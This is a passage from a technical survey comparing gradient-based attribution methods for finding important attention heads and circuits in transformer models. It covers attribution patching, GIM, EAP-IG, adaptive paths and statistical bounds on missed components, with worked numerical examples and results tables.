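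The MLP writes nothing in the direction that the metric measures, yet its score is strongly negative. This score is close to the effect of patching the MLP. Removing the MLP's output reduces the stream's length to 3, which raises the metric from 0.6 to 1. The head's score is less accurate, at about two thirds of the effect of patching the head.

The third column shows the scores after a common repair, which treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass. The direct scores now add up to the metric, apart from any constant that the normalisation layer adds. The head's score becomes exact, but the scores no longer include the MLP's effect through the divisor. Holding the divisor constant therefore shows more accurately which components contributed directly to the answer, but it doesn't always predict patching results better.

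Kramár and colleagues worked out when the repair makes the estimate more accurate for a model that only divides a vector by its length. Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and the patched one is (0, 1). The true output is (0, 1). The ordinary linear estimate is (1, 1), which is off by a distance of 1, while holding the divisor at its clean value of 1 gives exactly (0, 1). If patching instead only shortens the vector from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), the output stays at (1, 0). The ordinary estimate is then exactly right, but holding the divisor at 1 gives (0.9, 0).

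Fixing the divisor generally helps when the patched vector has the same length as the clean one or, with some exceptions, when the angle between them is more than 60 degrees. It often makes the estimate worse when the two vectors are close together. A single head usually contributes a small part of the residual stream, so Kramár and colleagues expect that fixing the divisor won't help for most heads. Nanda had proposed it for patching whole residual streams, where two vectors of similar length can point in very different directions.

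Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, combined a fixed divisor with changes to the other nonlinear parts of the network. They took the changes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the components of each layer. They replace the gradient in attribution patching with the coefficients from this procedure. In practice this means an ordinary backward pass in which certain quantities count as constants:

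- the divisors in normalisation layers
- the attention weights
- the factor $\Phi(x)$ in the activation function GELU, which is defined as $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1
- half of the output of each MLP gate, a step in some models that multiplies two numbers computed from the same input

The rule for GELU addresses a kind of saturation. At $x = -0.75$, GELU outputs −0.17 and its slope is almost exactly zero. The gradient therefore predicts that setting $x$ to zero would do nothing, although the output would rise by 0.17. If $\Phi(x)$ is treated as a constant, the slope is $\Phi(-0.75) = 0.227$, and multiplying by 0.75 gives the correct 0.17. This is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the function's value at $x$, so it is exact for a zero baseline. For a counterfactual baseline, it can be better or worse than the gradient.

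Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and their own method with patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, using a logit difference as the metric. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for their method. Pearson correlation is sensitive to extreme values, so a few badly wrong estimates may have caused the 0.006.

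For attention outputs, their method also correlated better with patching than attribution patching did, but by a smaller margin than for MLP outputs and the residual stream. We would expect this if attribution patching already works fairly well on attention outputs. The jump from 0.006 to 0.956 is therefore not the gain for attention heads. Zhang and Wang left the method out of their own comparison of per-head errors because it works at a different level of detail.

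### Self-repair

The backup heads that take over from ablated name movers are an example of self-repair, in which some components make up for the loss of others. If a name mover adds 1.0 to the logit difference and its backups replace 0.7 of that, patching measures an effect of only 0.3.

The score depends on how the backup heads respond to a partial loss. If they make up 70% of any reduction in the name mover's output, however small, the score is 0.3, the same as the patching result. If they respond only after the name mover has lost half of its output, the slope at the actual output is 1.0, and so is the score. This is more than three times the patching result, although it correctly gives what the name mover contributes on the ordinary run.

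Kramár and colleagues expect GradDrop to help somewhat, since blocking the layer that contains the backups removes their compensation from the estimate. They also doubt that researchers need a fast approximation for components whose removal later layers compensate for. The direct effect on the logits can be computed exactly for every component with little compute. It excludes compensation by later heads, but it misses heads that act indirectly, such as the S-inhibition heads.

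*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes self-repair inside the softmax. Suppose a head gives three positions the weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two positions hold the same information, with $c = 1$ for both, and the third holds nothing useful, so $c = 0$. The head contributes 0.98 to the metric. If we block attention to the first position, the softmax moves nearly all of its weight to the second, and the contribution falls by only 0.02. Blocking both useful positions removes the entire 0.98.

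The gradient with respect to an attention logit is small for the same reason:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial \ell_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(c_{ij} - \bar c_i)$$

The gradient with respect to the first position's logit is $0.49 \times (1 - 0.98) = 0.01$. Edin and colleagues prove that this gradient approaches zero whenever all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally. An earlier head that makes this head attend to the first position will get a low score, because its influence passes through that logit.

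The QK fix would not help here, although this looks like saturation. Changing one logit has only a small effect, so the gradient and patching agree, as with the redundant pair of heads. In a saturated softmax, by contrast, a large change to one logit has a large effect that the gradient does not predict.

Edin and colleagues argue that both positions deserve credit. They compare the case to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same time. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so preventing one would not have saved the prisoner, but it would be odd to conclude that neither soldier was responsible. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed should get no credit. By this standard, a backup head that is inactive on the ordinary run would score zero, and two active heads that duplicate each other would both score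 highly.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways. First, it recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature, dividing the logits by a number $T$ greater than 1 before exponentiating, which makes the weights more even. With $T = 2$, the weights in the example become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and $A(c - \bar c)$ for the first position rises from 0.01 to 0.04. (Differentiating with respect to the original logits would add a factor of $1/T$ and give 0.02.) It rises because the useless third position now has more weight in the average $\bar c$.

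The second change is to hold the divisors in normalisation layers constant. Removing a component shortens the residual stream vector, so these layers divide by a smaller number and amplify what remains. Edin and colleagues count this as another form of self-repair and want to exclude it.

The third is to halve gradients wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Suppose a query is $4X$, a key is $5X$ and $X = 3$. Their product is $12 \times 15 = 180$, so setting $X$ to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient at $X = 3$ is 120, and multiplying it by 3 gives 360, because the product rule counts the effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects this, but it is wrong if patching changes only one of the two quantities. When an earlier head changes the values that a later head reads but not where the later head attends, the ordinary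 gradient is already right for that step, and GIM's estimate is half the effect.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark for finding circuits, which covers four kinds of task and models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps only the highest-scoring connections and replaces the others with their counterfactual values. One measure is how much of the model's performance the circuit retains, averaged over circuit sizes, and another is how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's. GIM did better than other methods on most tasks by the first measure and about as well as a path-integration method by the second.

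Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effect of patching single heads and got much worse results. The error for the five most influential heads was higher than with ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For six of the tasks, the table gives this error and the share of the true top five heads that each method found.

| Model and task | Top-5 error, attribution patching | Top-5 error, GIM | Top-5 overlap, attribution patching | Top-5 overlap, GIM |
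|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 54.7% | 87.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 69.5% | 67.2% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 34.1% | 81.6% | 72.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 25.7% | 86.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 77.7% | 47.3% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 71.4% | 46.2% | 24.4% |

The two evaluations measure different things. The circuit benchmark removes many connections at once, so a method that gives redundant components high scores will keep at least one of them and preserve the behaviour. Zhang and Wang remove one head at a time and count any difference from the measured effect as an error. In their test, two redundant heads should each score zero, but GIM is designed to score both highly. Zhang and Wang make this distinction and say their results don't invalidate GIM for its intended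 use.

This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If GIM only added redundant heads to the list, it would be surprising that it finds 22 percentage points fewer of the most influential heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A better test would compare both methods' scores with the effects of removing several heads at once.

It is also unclear whether Zhang and Wang tested all of GIM. They followed the public implementation but describe only the change to the softmax. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but that median can improve while the estimates for the top five heads get worse.

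In the earlier version of their paper, Edin and colleagues say they can't establish that correcting self-repair causes GIM's improvement, because a higher temperature also changes the gradients in other ways. In tests that ranked the words of a prompt by importance, the temperature change helped for most models but sometimes made the rankings worse for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than those of the others, but the researchers couldn't show that this was the cause.

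### Frozen attention patterns

Another way to deal with the softmax is to leave it out of the backward pass by treating the attention weights as constants. A head's output is then a fixed weighted sum of its value vectors, so softmax saturation no longer affects the gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do this, and so does *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a method from Anthropic for drawing attribution graphs. These graphs show how features (interpretable directions in a model's activations) influence one another on a single prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with these features and fixes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a linear sum of contributions from earlier features, so the attributions add up without approximation error.

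But frozen attention leaves out every effect that comes from changing where a head attends. In the running example, suppose a name mover attends only to "Jessica" and the first "Michael". Copying "Jessica" raises the logit difference ($c = 2$), and copying "Michael" lowers it ($c = -2$). Without the S-inhibition heads, both names have the same attention logit, so the name mover splits its attention evenly and contributes nothing to the logit difference. The S-inhibition heads lower the attention logit for "Michael" by 1.5. The attention weights become 0.82 on "Jessica" and 0.18 on "Michael", and the name mover adds 1.27 to the logit difference.

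The effect of the S-inhibition heads through this name mover is therefore 1.27. The ordinary gradient gives 0.89, which is too low because the softmax has started to flatten. With frozen attention, the score for this route is exactly zero, so an attribution graph would show the name mover copying "Jessica" but not why it attends to that name.

How much this loses in practice depends on the model. Edin and colleagues compared several methods for ranking input words, one of which treats attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. They scored each method by how far the model's output fell when they removed the words it ranked highest, so a higher score is better. The table shows their results for three Llama models on a fact-checking task.

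| Model | Gradient times input | Frozen attention and divisors | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Freezing did better than the plain gradient in the two smaller models but much worse in the largest. GIM, which also fixes the divisors but keeps the gradient through the attention weights, did best in all three. This fits Edin and colleagues' warning that freezing attention can discard crucial information. But the methods differ in other ways, and the test concerns words rather than attention heads.

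QK attribution supplies some of the missing information. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) as an addition to attribution graphs. It relies on the fact that queries and keys are linear in the residual stream once we fix the normalisation divisors. If the stream at position $i$ is a sum of parts $u_a$ and the stream at position $j$ a sum of parts $w_b$, then

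$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sum_{a,b}\frac{(W_Q u_a)\cdot(W_K w_b)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of parts, one on the query side and one on the key side. The parts can be features or the outputs of earlier heads. The sum is exact for any prompt and doesn't involve a gradient.

For the name mover, suppose the query has two parts. One matches any name, and the other comes from the S-inhibition heads. Adding up the terms over the key side might give the following logits:

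| Part of the query | Logit for "Jessica" | Logit for "Michael" |
|---|---|---|
| Matches any name | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| From the S-inhibition heads | 0 | −1.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The first part explains why the head attends to names at all. It contributes equally to both names, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The whole gap of 1.5 comes from the S-inhibition heads. A large contribution to one logit therefore means little until researchers compare it with the contributions to competing positions.

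With 100 parts on each side, QK attribution produces 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. It also explains the attention logits, not the metric. To predict how much the S-inhibition heads raise the logit difference, we still have to pass the change in attention logits through the softmax. In this example, the gradient gives an increase of 0.89, while recomputing the attention weights, as the QK fix does, gives the full 1.27.

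## Does integrating along a path find the important heads more reliably?

A single gradient can miss a head if the metric has levelled off at the head's actual output. Researchers usually address this by averaging gradients along a path from the baseline. If only one head's output varies along the path, the result equals the effect of patching that head, so integrating has no advantage over patching. The methods in use therefore vary many heads' outputs together, or vary the prompt and recompute the heads' outputs. The resulting circuits usually preserve more of the model's behaviour than circuits from a single gradient, but there is much less evidence that these methods rank individual heads better.

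### What each method moves

Hao and colleagues, in *Self-Attention Attribution*, scale all the attention weights in one layer from zero up to their actual values. Let $A$ hold the weights of every head in the layer and $A_h$ those of head $h$. The attribution is

$$\text{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each attention weight gets its own score, and adding up a head's entries gives a score for the head. Scaling the weights by $\alpha$ also scales each head's output by $\alpha$, because the value vectors come from earlier layers and stay the same. The head's total is therefore the joint-path integral $J_h$ for the heads of one layer, with a baseline of zero. By completeness, the totals in a layer add up to the effect of removing all of its attention.

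Because the method scales only one layer at a time, redundant heads get credit only if they are in the same layer. If one head of a redundant pair is in layer 9 and the other is in layer 10, the layer 10 head keeps the metric up while the method scales layer 9, so the layer 9 head scores zero. The reverse happens when the method scales layer 10, so it misses both heads, as ablating them one at a time would.

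Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves the input instead. The researcher interpolates between a baseline input $x'$ and the actual input $x$, and every head's output changes in response. With $x_\alpha = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, the conductance of head $h$ is

$$C_h = \int_0^1 \nabla_h M(x_\alpha)\cdot\frac{d h(x_\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is how much the metric responds to changes in the head's output, and the second is how fast that output is changing at that point on the path. Conductances add up to the total change in the metric for any set of components that all information must pass through exactly once. The heads of one layer don't meet this condition because the residual stream also carries information past them, so the stream's own conductance must be added to get the total.

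Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also move the input, from the counterfactual prompt to the clean one. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the connection from component $u$ to a later component $v$. Leaving aside their sign convention, the score is

$$E_{u\to v} = (a_u - b_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

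$a_u$ and $b_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and counterfactual prompts, $x$ and $x'$ are the word vectors of the two prompts, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. In the running example, the prompts differ only in the second "Michael", so one word vector moves from "Ashley" to "Michael" and all later activations change as a result. With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to attribution patching.

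We can score a whole head by taking the gradient at the head's own output instead of at $v$. This score equals the sum of the signed scores of all the connections that leave the head. Some researchers sum the absolute values instead. A head whose two connections score 1.0 and −0.8 would then score 1.8 instead of 0.2. Cancellation no longer makes the head look unimportant, but the score greatly overstates the effect of removing it.

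### An average gradient times a full difference

EAP-IG looks like integrated gradients, but completeness doesn't hold for its head scores. Ordinary integrated gradients can multiply the average gradient by the whole distance because each input moves at a constant speed. A head's output usually doesn't, since the layers before it are nonlinear. Conductance multiplies the gradient by the head's movement at each point and then adds up the products. EAP-IG averages the gradient first and multiplies by the total movement afterwards. With bars for averages over the path, the difference is a covariance:

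$$C_h - E_h = \int_0^1 (g - \bar g)\cdot(\dot h - \bar{\dot h})\,d\alpha$$

where $g$ is the gradient at the head's output and $\dot h$ is the speed of the output. The two scores agree if either the gradient or the speed is constant. If the head does most of its moving where the metric is most sensitive to it, EAP-IG gives it too little credit.

The redundant pair $h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$ shows the consequence. Suppose both heads go from 0 to 1 as the input moves along the path, but head 1 reaches 1 halfway along, while head 2 rises steadily to the end. Patching both heads together has an effect of 1.

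| Method | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the clean run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching one head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight joint path of head outputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conductance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, exact integral | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG, five points | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Average of clean and counterfactual gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Head 1 changes only in the first half of the path, where its gradient, $1 - h_2$, averages 0.75. EAP-IG uses the average over the whole path, 0.5, so its scores fall a quarter short of the total. With five points, the shortfall is larger, because the sum includes the clean end of the path, where both gradients are zero, but not the counterfactual end. Even so, EAP-IG gives both heads positive scores, while the clean gradient and single-head patching give them zero.

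The sum can also be too high. If one head only passes on what an earlier head wrote, with $h_2 = h_1$ and $M = h_2$, then each scores 1 although the metric changes by only 1. This is the double counting that Nanda warned about for heads in different layers, and averaging gradients doesn't prevent it.

One version of EAP-IG avoids the mismatch by interpolating the components' outputs directly. It has to interpolate separately for each group of components that the model computes in parallel, such as the heads of one layer, because changing an earlier layer's outputs would also change those of later layers. For GPT-2 small's 12 layers of heads, five points per layer require 60 forward and 60 backward passes. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to 180 forward passes. Patching all 144 heads takes 144 forward passes, and interpolating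 the input with five points takes the equivalent of about 16.

### Better circuits without better estimates

Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by faithfulness, which is how well a circuit performs when the rest of the model receives counterfactual activations. If $M_C$ is the metric with only the circuit intact, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{M_C - M_{\text{counterfactual}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

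On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on counterfactual ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.3 when run on its own therefore has a faithfulness of 0.60.

A greedy search built circuits from the scores, starting at the logits and repeatedly adding the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit. The circuits had between 30 and 2,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The experiments covered six tasks and also included circuits built from exact patching scores, to show how well single-connection effects would do with no approximation error.

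| Task | EAP-IG compared with attribution patching | Compared with exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Both level off near 0.6 | Patching quickly passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | Similar, both pass 0.8 | Patching slightly better in circuits up to 500 connections |
| Greater-Than | About 0.1 better in small circuits | No clear winner |
| Capital to country | At least 0.2 better at all sizes | No clear winner |
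| Subject-verb agreement | Far better | Both avoid attribution patching's failure |
| Word to category | Far better, and the gap grows with size | The KL version of EAP-IG reaches full faithfulness, patching does not |

On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching found no useful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections. The task needs the connection from the word vectors to the first MLP, but attribution patching scored it too low. It also selected many heads that had no incoming connections in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues removed these heads because they receive only counterfactual input, and this left the circuits of 100 and 200 connections empty. EAP-IG gave the connection to the first MLP a high score, so part of its advantage has little to do with ranking heads.

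The measurements don't clearly show that EAP-IG estimates patching effects better than attribution patching, which is the expected reason for it to find better circuits. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with patching than attribution patching's did on every task, always above 0.8. But over all connections, its ranking agreed less with patching than attribution patching's did, by Kendall's $\tau$. Among the top connections, it agreed better only for lists of up to about 50.

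A more likely explanation is that the faithfulness test replaces thousands of connections at once rather than one at a time, so redundant components matter. A score that averages over partly replaced states can detect these components, while patching single connections can't. This doesn't explain the indirect-object task, where circuits from exact patching were much more faithful than those from either gradient method.

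Hanna and colleagues also found that listing the right components doesn't guarantee a working circuit. The smallest attribution-patching circuit that included 90% of the heads in the published indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of zero, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. Both circuits could still satisfy a researcher who wants only a list of heads. EAP-IG was better than attribution patching at recovering the components of the published Greater-Than circuit. On the indirect-object task, it was better at first but slightly worse once the list included most of the published circuit.

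Five points were enough for these results, and circuits from three were about as faithful, although integrated gradients usually need at least 20. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer points were enough here because finding circuits may not require an accurate integral, and because a matched pair of prompts is probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

They also tried averaging just two gradients, one from the clean run and one from the counterfactual run. For a metric in which heads interact only in pairs, this average exactly equals the straight joint-path integral, which is why it gives the right sum in the table of redundant heads. EAP-IG with five points beat the average only on subject-verb agreement, so much of EAP-IG's benefit may come from using any gradient from outside the clean run. EAP-IG with two points did worse, because one is the clean prompt and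 the other is only halfway to the counterfactual.

Unlike attribution patching, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as its metric, because only one of its five gradients, the one from the clean run, is always zero. The KL version did especially well on the word-to-category task. Hanna and colleagues warn that this may be because it left out important heads that work against the right answer.

### A path that adapts to the model

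In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked at the gradient for one connection along the straight path between two indirect-object prompts. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so only the middle contributed much. They concluded that the path should avoid such flat regions.

Their path starts at the clean values $\gamma_0$ and takes steps that bring the model's output $G$ closer to its output on the counterfactual prompt:

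$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma}\,\big\lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x')\big\rVert^2$$

They then average the metric's gradient over the points and multiply by the full difference in activation, as EAP-IG does.

Flat regions correctly contribute zero to a true path integral because the metric doesn't change there. They distort EAP-IG scores because EAP-IG averages the gradient over the whole path without accounting for where the head's activation changes. If the activation changes mainly in the middle, the zero gradients at both ends shrink the head's score. Conductance would fix this without a new path, but neither Hanna and colleagues nor Zhang, Dong and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

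The paper describes the adaptive path as ending at the counterfactual values, but the update rule doesn't guarantee this. Dividing by the length of $g_j$ makes every step one unit long, so five steps cover at most five units, however far apart the prompts are, and 20 steps can cover four times that distance. The number of steps therefore changes which points the method samples, whereas in ordinary integration it would only change the accuracy. This may be one reason why faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps, though the paper attributes the fall to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

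In the main tests on GPT-2 small, the adaptive path did better than the straight one. Its largest gain over EAP-IG was about 23 points, on subject-verb agreement with 1.0% or 1.3% of the connections kept. The paper highlights a smaller gain on the indirect-object task with 2.5% kept, where faithfulness was 80.1% for the adaptive path, 62.5% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for attribution patching. That circuit size is unusually favourable to the adaptive path. With 1.9% kept, the adaptive path scored 65.2% and EAP-IG 65.1%. EAP-IG's faithfulness then fell as the circuit grew from 2.2% to 2.5%, while the adaptive path's kept rising.

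An average over circuit sizes is less sensitive to such dips. The table averages the published figures over seven sizes, from 0.7% to 2.5% of the connections.

| Task | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 35% | 51% | 56% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 36% | 55% | 69% |
| Gender bias in pronouns | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Capital to country | 31% | 82% | 87% |
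| Word to category | 27% | 36% | 43% |
| Greater-Than | 91% | 96% | 97% |

EAP-IG beats a single gradient by 4 to 51 points. The adaptive path adds another 1 to 14, but the Greater-Than figures are uncertain because two tables in the paper give conflicting results for which method did better with 2.5% of the connections. In GPT-2 XL, the advantage on the indirect-object task nearly disappears, and the three methods average 75%, 76% and 77% over similar fractions. Choosing well may be easier in that model because it has 2.2 million connections, so a circuit with 2.5% of them includes about 56,000.

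On the indirect-object task, scoring took 13 seconds for attribution patching, 50 seconds for EAP-IG and 233 seconds for the adaptive path. A researcher studying 144 heads could instead use that time to patch each head exactly.

### Benchmarks and stability

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public benchmark that provides fixed counterfactual prompts and a private test set so that researchers can compare methods on equal terms. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on this benchmark that scored each entry by the area under its faithfulness curve across circuit sizes.

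The most effective strategies in the competition included combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes one entry that combined the scores for each connection by taking their average, minimum or maximum. The entry also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower but more precise way to find circuits. If combining and filtering scores improves circuits this much, noise in the scores is probably a serious source of error, and a more accurate integral on the same prompts wouldn't remove that noise.

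Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this instability in EAP-IG and found that its circuits varied considerably when they resampled or rephrased the prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, cite earlier findings that different counterfactual prompt designs for the same task also lead to systematically different circuits. They add that the two prompts have to match in length and in how they split into tokens. Otherwise, the difference in a head's output mixes the change under study with accidental changes in wording. Matched pairs are easy to make for a template like the indirect-object task but hard for ordinary text.

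Some of their measurements suggest that one wording of a prompt can be a poor sample on some tasks. They rephrased each of 100 prompts five times and took the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. On the indirect-object task, the average distance between the gradients of two rephrasings of the same prompt was 57% of the distance between the averaged gradients of two different prompts. It was 81% on a task about the colours of objects and only 13% on a version of subject-verb agreement. These are gradients for weights, so they don't directly measure how much a head's score varies.

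The proposed alternative, Spectral Circuit Analysis, ranks the heads without a counterfactual prompt, although the metric still needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one. The method averages the gradients over rephrasings of each prompt and stacks the results for all prompts into a matrix for each layer. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of each matrix, which are the directions the prompts share. A head scores highly if its weights have a large component in these directions and the layer's gradients agree across prompts.

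On six tasks in GPT-2 small, they patched the highest-ranked heads together and compared the effects. Their method ranked heads about as well as attribution patching and EAP-IG, or better, and on four tasks it did better than both within the first ten heads. On the indirect-object task, the top ten heads from EAP-IG and from their method all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found. This is direct evidence that EAP-IG can rank the top heads well, but it also shows that a method without any path can do equally well, at least by this measure. The patching results don't show whether the rankings change less when the wording changes.

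### Inputs that no prompt produces

Most points on these paths are states the model would never reach on real text. A vector halfway between "Michael" and "Ashley" doesn't belong to any word. When Hao and colleagues scale the attention weights by one half, they add up to one half, which no softmax can produce. The model wasn't trained on such states, so its behavior there may not be sensible, yet each point counts as much in the average as the real prompt does.

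Suppose a head is inactive on both prompts but becomes active on the blended word vectors. Its output is the same on both prompts, so EAP-IG gives it a score of zero. It may still affect other heads' scores by changing their gradients at the blended points. A researcher could not detect this by comparing the two real runs.

Patching also puts the model in an artificial state, since it combines one head's counterfactual output with the clean outputs of all the others. But it measures the response to the state the researcher chose to test. Averaging the clean and counterfactual gradients avoids the problem because both come from real prompts. This average did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks, so most of the improvement apparently doesn't require blended inputs.

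### Should the scores add up?

Defenders of integrated gradients argue from axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed properties that any attribution should have and showed that their method has them, including completeness, which requires the scores to add up to a fixed total. Without that requirement, two redundant heads can both score zero, as they do under ablation, or the same loss can be counted twice when two heads cooperate. The reply to the sceptical commenter on Apollo Research's post made a version of this argument. Sceptics doubt that there is a natural way to divide credit for a joint result. In Edin and colleagues' example, both soldiers are responsible for the prisoner's death, and it would be strange to call each half responsible only because there were two.

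Redundant heads are a good test of both positions. Suppose that ten heads can each supply the answer alone, so that together they contribute $1 - \prod_i (1 - h_i)$, and an eleventh head independently adds 0.2. With all heads on, the metric is 1.2. On the joint path, the slope for each redundant head is $(1-t)^9$, and the integral is

$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^9\,dt = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

| Score | Each redundant head | Independent head | Sum over all 11 |
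|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gradient, or removing one head | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Joint-path integral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Counterfactual gradient, or restoring one head | 1 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Only the joint path gives the correct total, but it ranks the independent head first. A circuit containing only that head would keep 0.2 of the 1.2, while a circuit containing any one of the redundant heads would keep 1.0. The more copies the model has of an important head, the lower each copy ranks. With only two copies, each would score 0.5 and rank above the independent head.

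The counterfactual gradient fits the sceptics' intuition, since it gives full credit to every head that would have been enough on its own. It selects the best single head but does worse than the joint path for a circuit of two, where it would choose two redundant heads and keep 1.0. The joint-path ranking would choose the independent head and one redundant head and keep the full 1.2. Neither score is better for every circuit size, so completeness can't be what makes a ranking useful for this purpose.

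Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total. For the earlier pair of redundant heads, the straight joint path gave 0.5 to each, while conductance gave 0.75 to one and 0.25 to the other, and both divisions add up to 1. The straight line treats interchangeable inputs equally because they change together, but heads responding to a changing input may change at different points along the path. A head can receive a larger share just because it switches on earlier along an artificial path. The axioms therefore support integrated gradients much more strongly for a network's inputs than for its heads.

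For selecting heads, recomputing the scores handles this example better than any fixed division of credit. A researcher can start from the counterfactual run, restore the head with the highest score and take the gradient again. This selects one of the redundant heads first. The scores of the other nine then drop to zero, so the independent head is selected second.

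## How can doubtful scores be detected and corrected?

The most direct way to check a score is to patch the head. Kramár and colleagues call this verification. They patch heads in order of absolute score, largest first, so heads that strongly lower the metric are also checked early.

Verification removes false positives, but it misses influential heads ranked below the point where the researcher stops, such as L4H11, the underrated head in GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore also want an upper bound on the size of any missed effect, or better estimates for the heads they haven't patched.

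### Bounding what was missed

Kramár and colleagues get such a limit by patching many unverified components at once:

1. Set aside the components with the highest scores.
2. Put each remaining component into a subset with a small probability $p$.
3. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the change in the metric.
4. Repeat with new random subsets.
5. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it.

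If the components' effects are additive, the other components in the subsets contribute equally to both averages, so the difference $d_n$ estimates the effect of component $n$. Every run provides some information about every component.

The next step is to ask whether a component could have an effect as large as some threshold $\theta$. With $e_n$ as the standard error of the difference, the test statistic is

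$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |d_n|}{e_n}$$

If the difference is 0.05, its standard error is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2, then $t_n = 3$, and a component with a true effect of 0.2 would produce a difference this small only about 0.1% of the time. The researcher repeats this calculation for every component and finds the lowest threshold at which even the least certain result reaches the chosen confidence level. The researcher can then conclude, for example, "with 99% confidence, no unverified component has an effect above 0.2". This conclusion needs no correction for the number of components, because it can be wrong only if the test fails on a component whose true effect is above the threshold.

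Kramár and colleagues tried this test after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On a single pair of prompts, they found the largest missed component fairly early. On a set of many prompt pairs, no large component had been missed, and the bound kept falling as they sampled more subsets. The test also took much less compute on this set than verifying 1,024 components on every pair, because each random subset can use a different pair.

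The stated confidence covers sampling noise but not interactions between components. For the redundant pair $h_1 + h_2 - h_1h_2$, patching either head alone has no effect. With $p = 0.03$, the subsets that contain $h_1$ also contain $h_2$ 3% of the time, so the test estimates an effect of 0.03 rather than 0. This error is small, but such errors can add up when a component interacts with thousands of others. The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that this was usually true, but they suggest bootstrapping, which resamples the measurements, as a slower and possibly more reliable alternative.

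The random-subset test has little use for whole heads on a few prompts. In GPT-2 small, patching each of the 144 heads takes fewer runs than testing enough random subsets to be useful. The test is more helpful when the components are neurons, or heads split by token position.

### Adding the curvature

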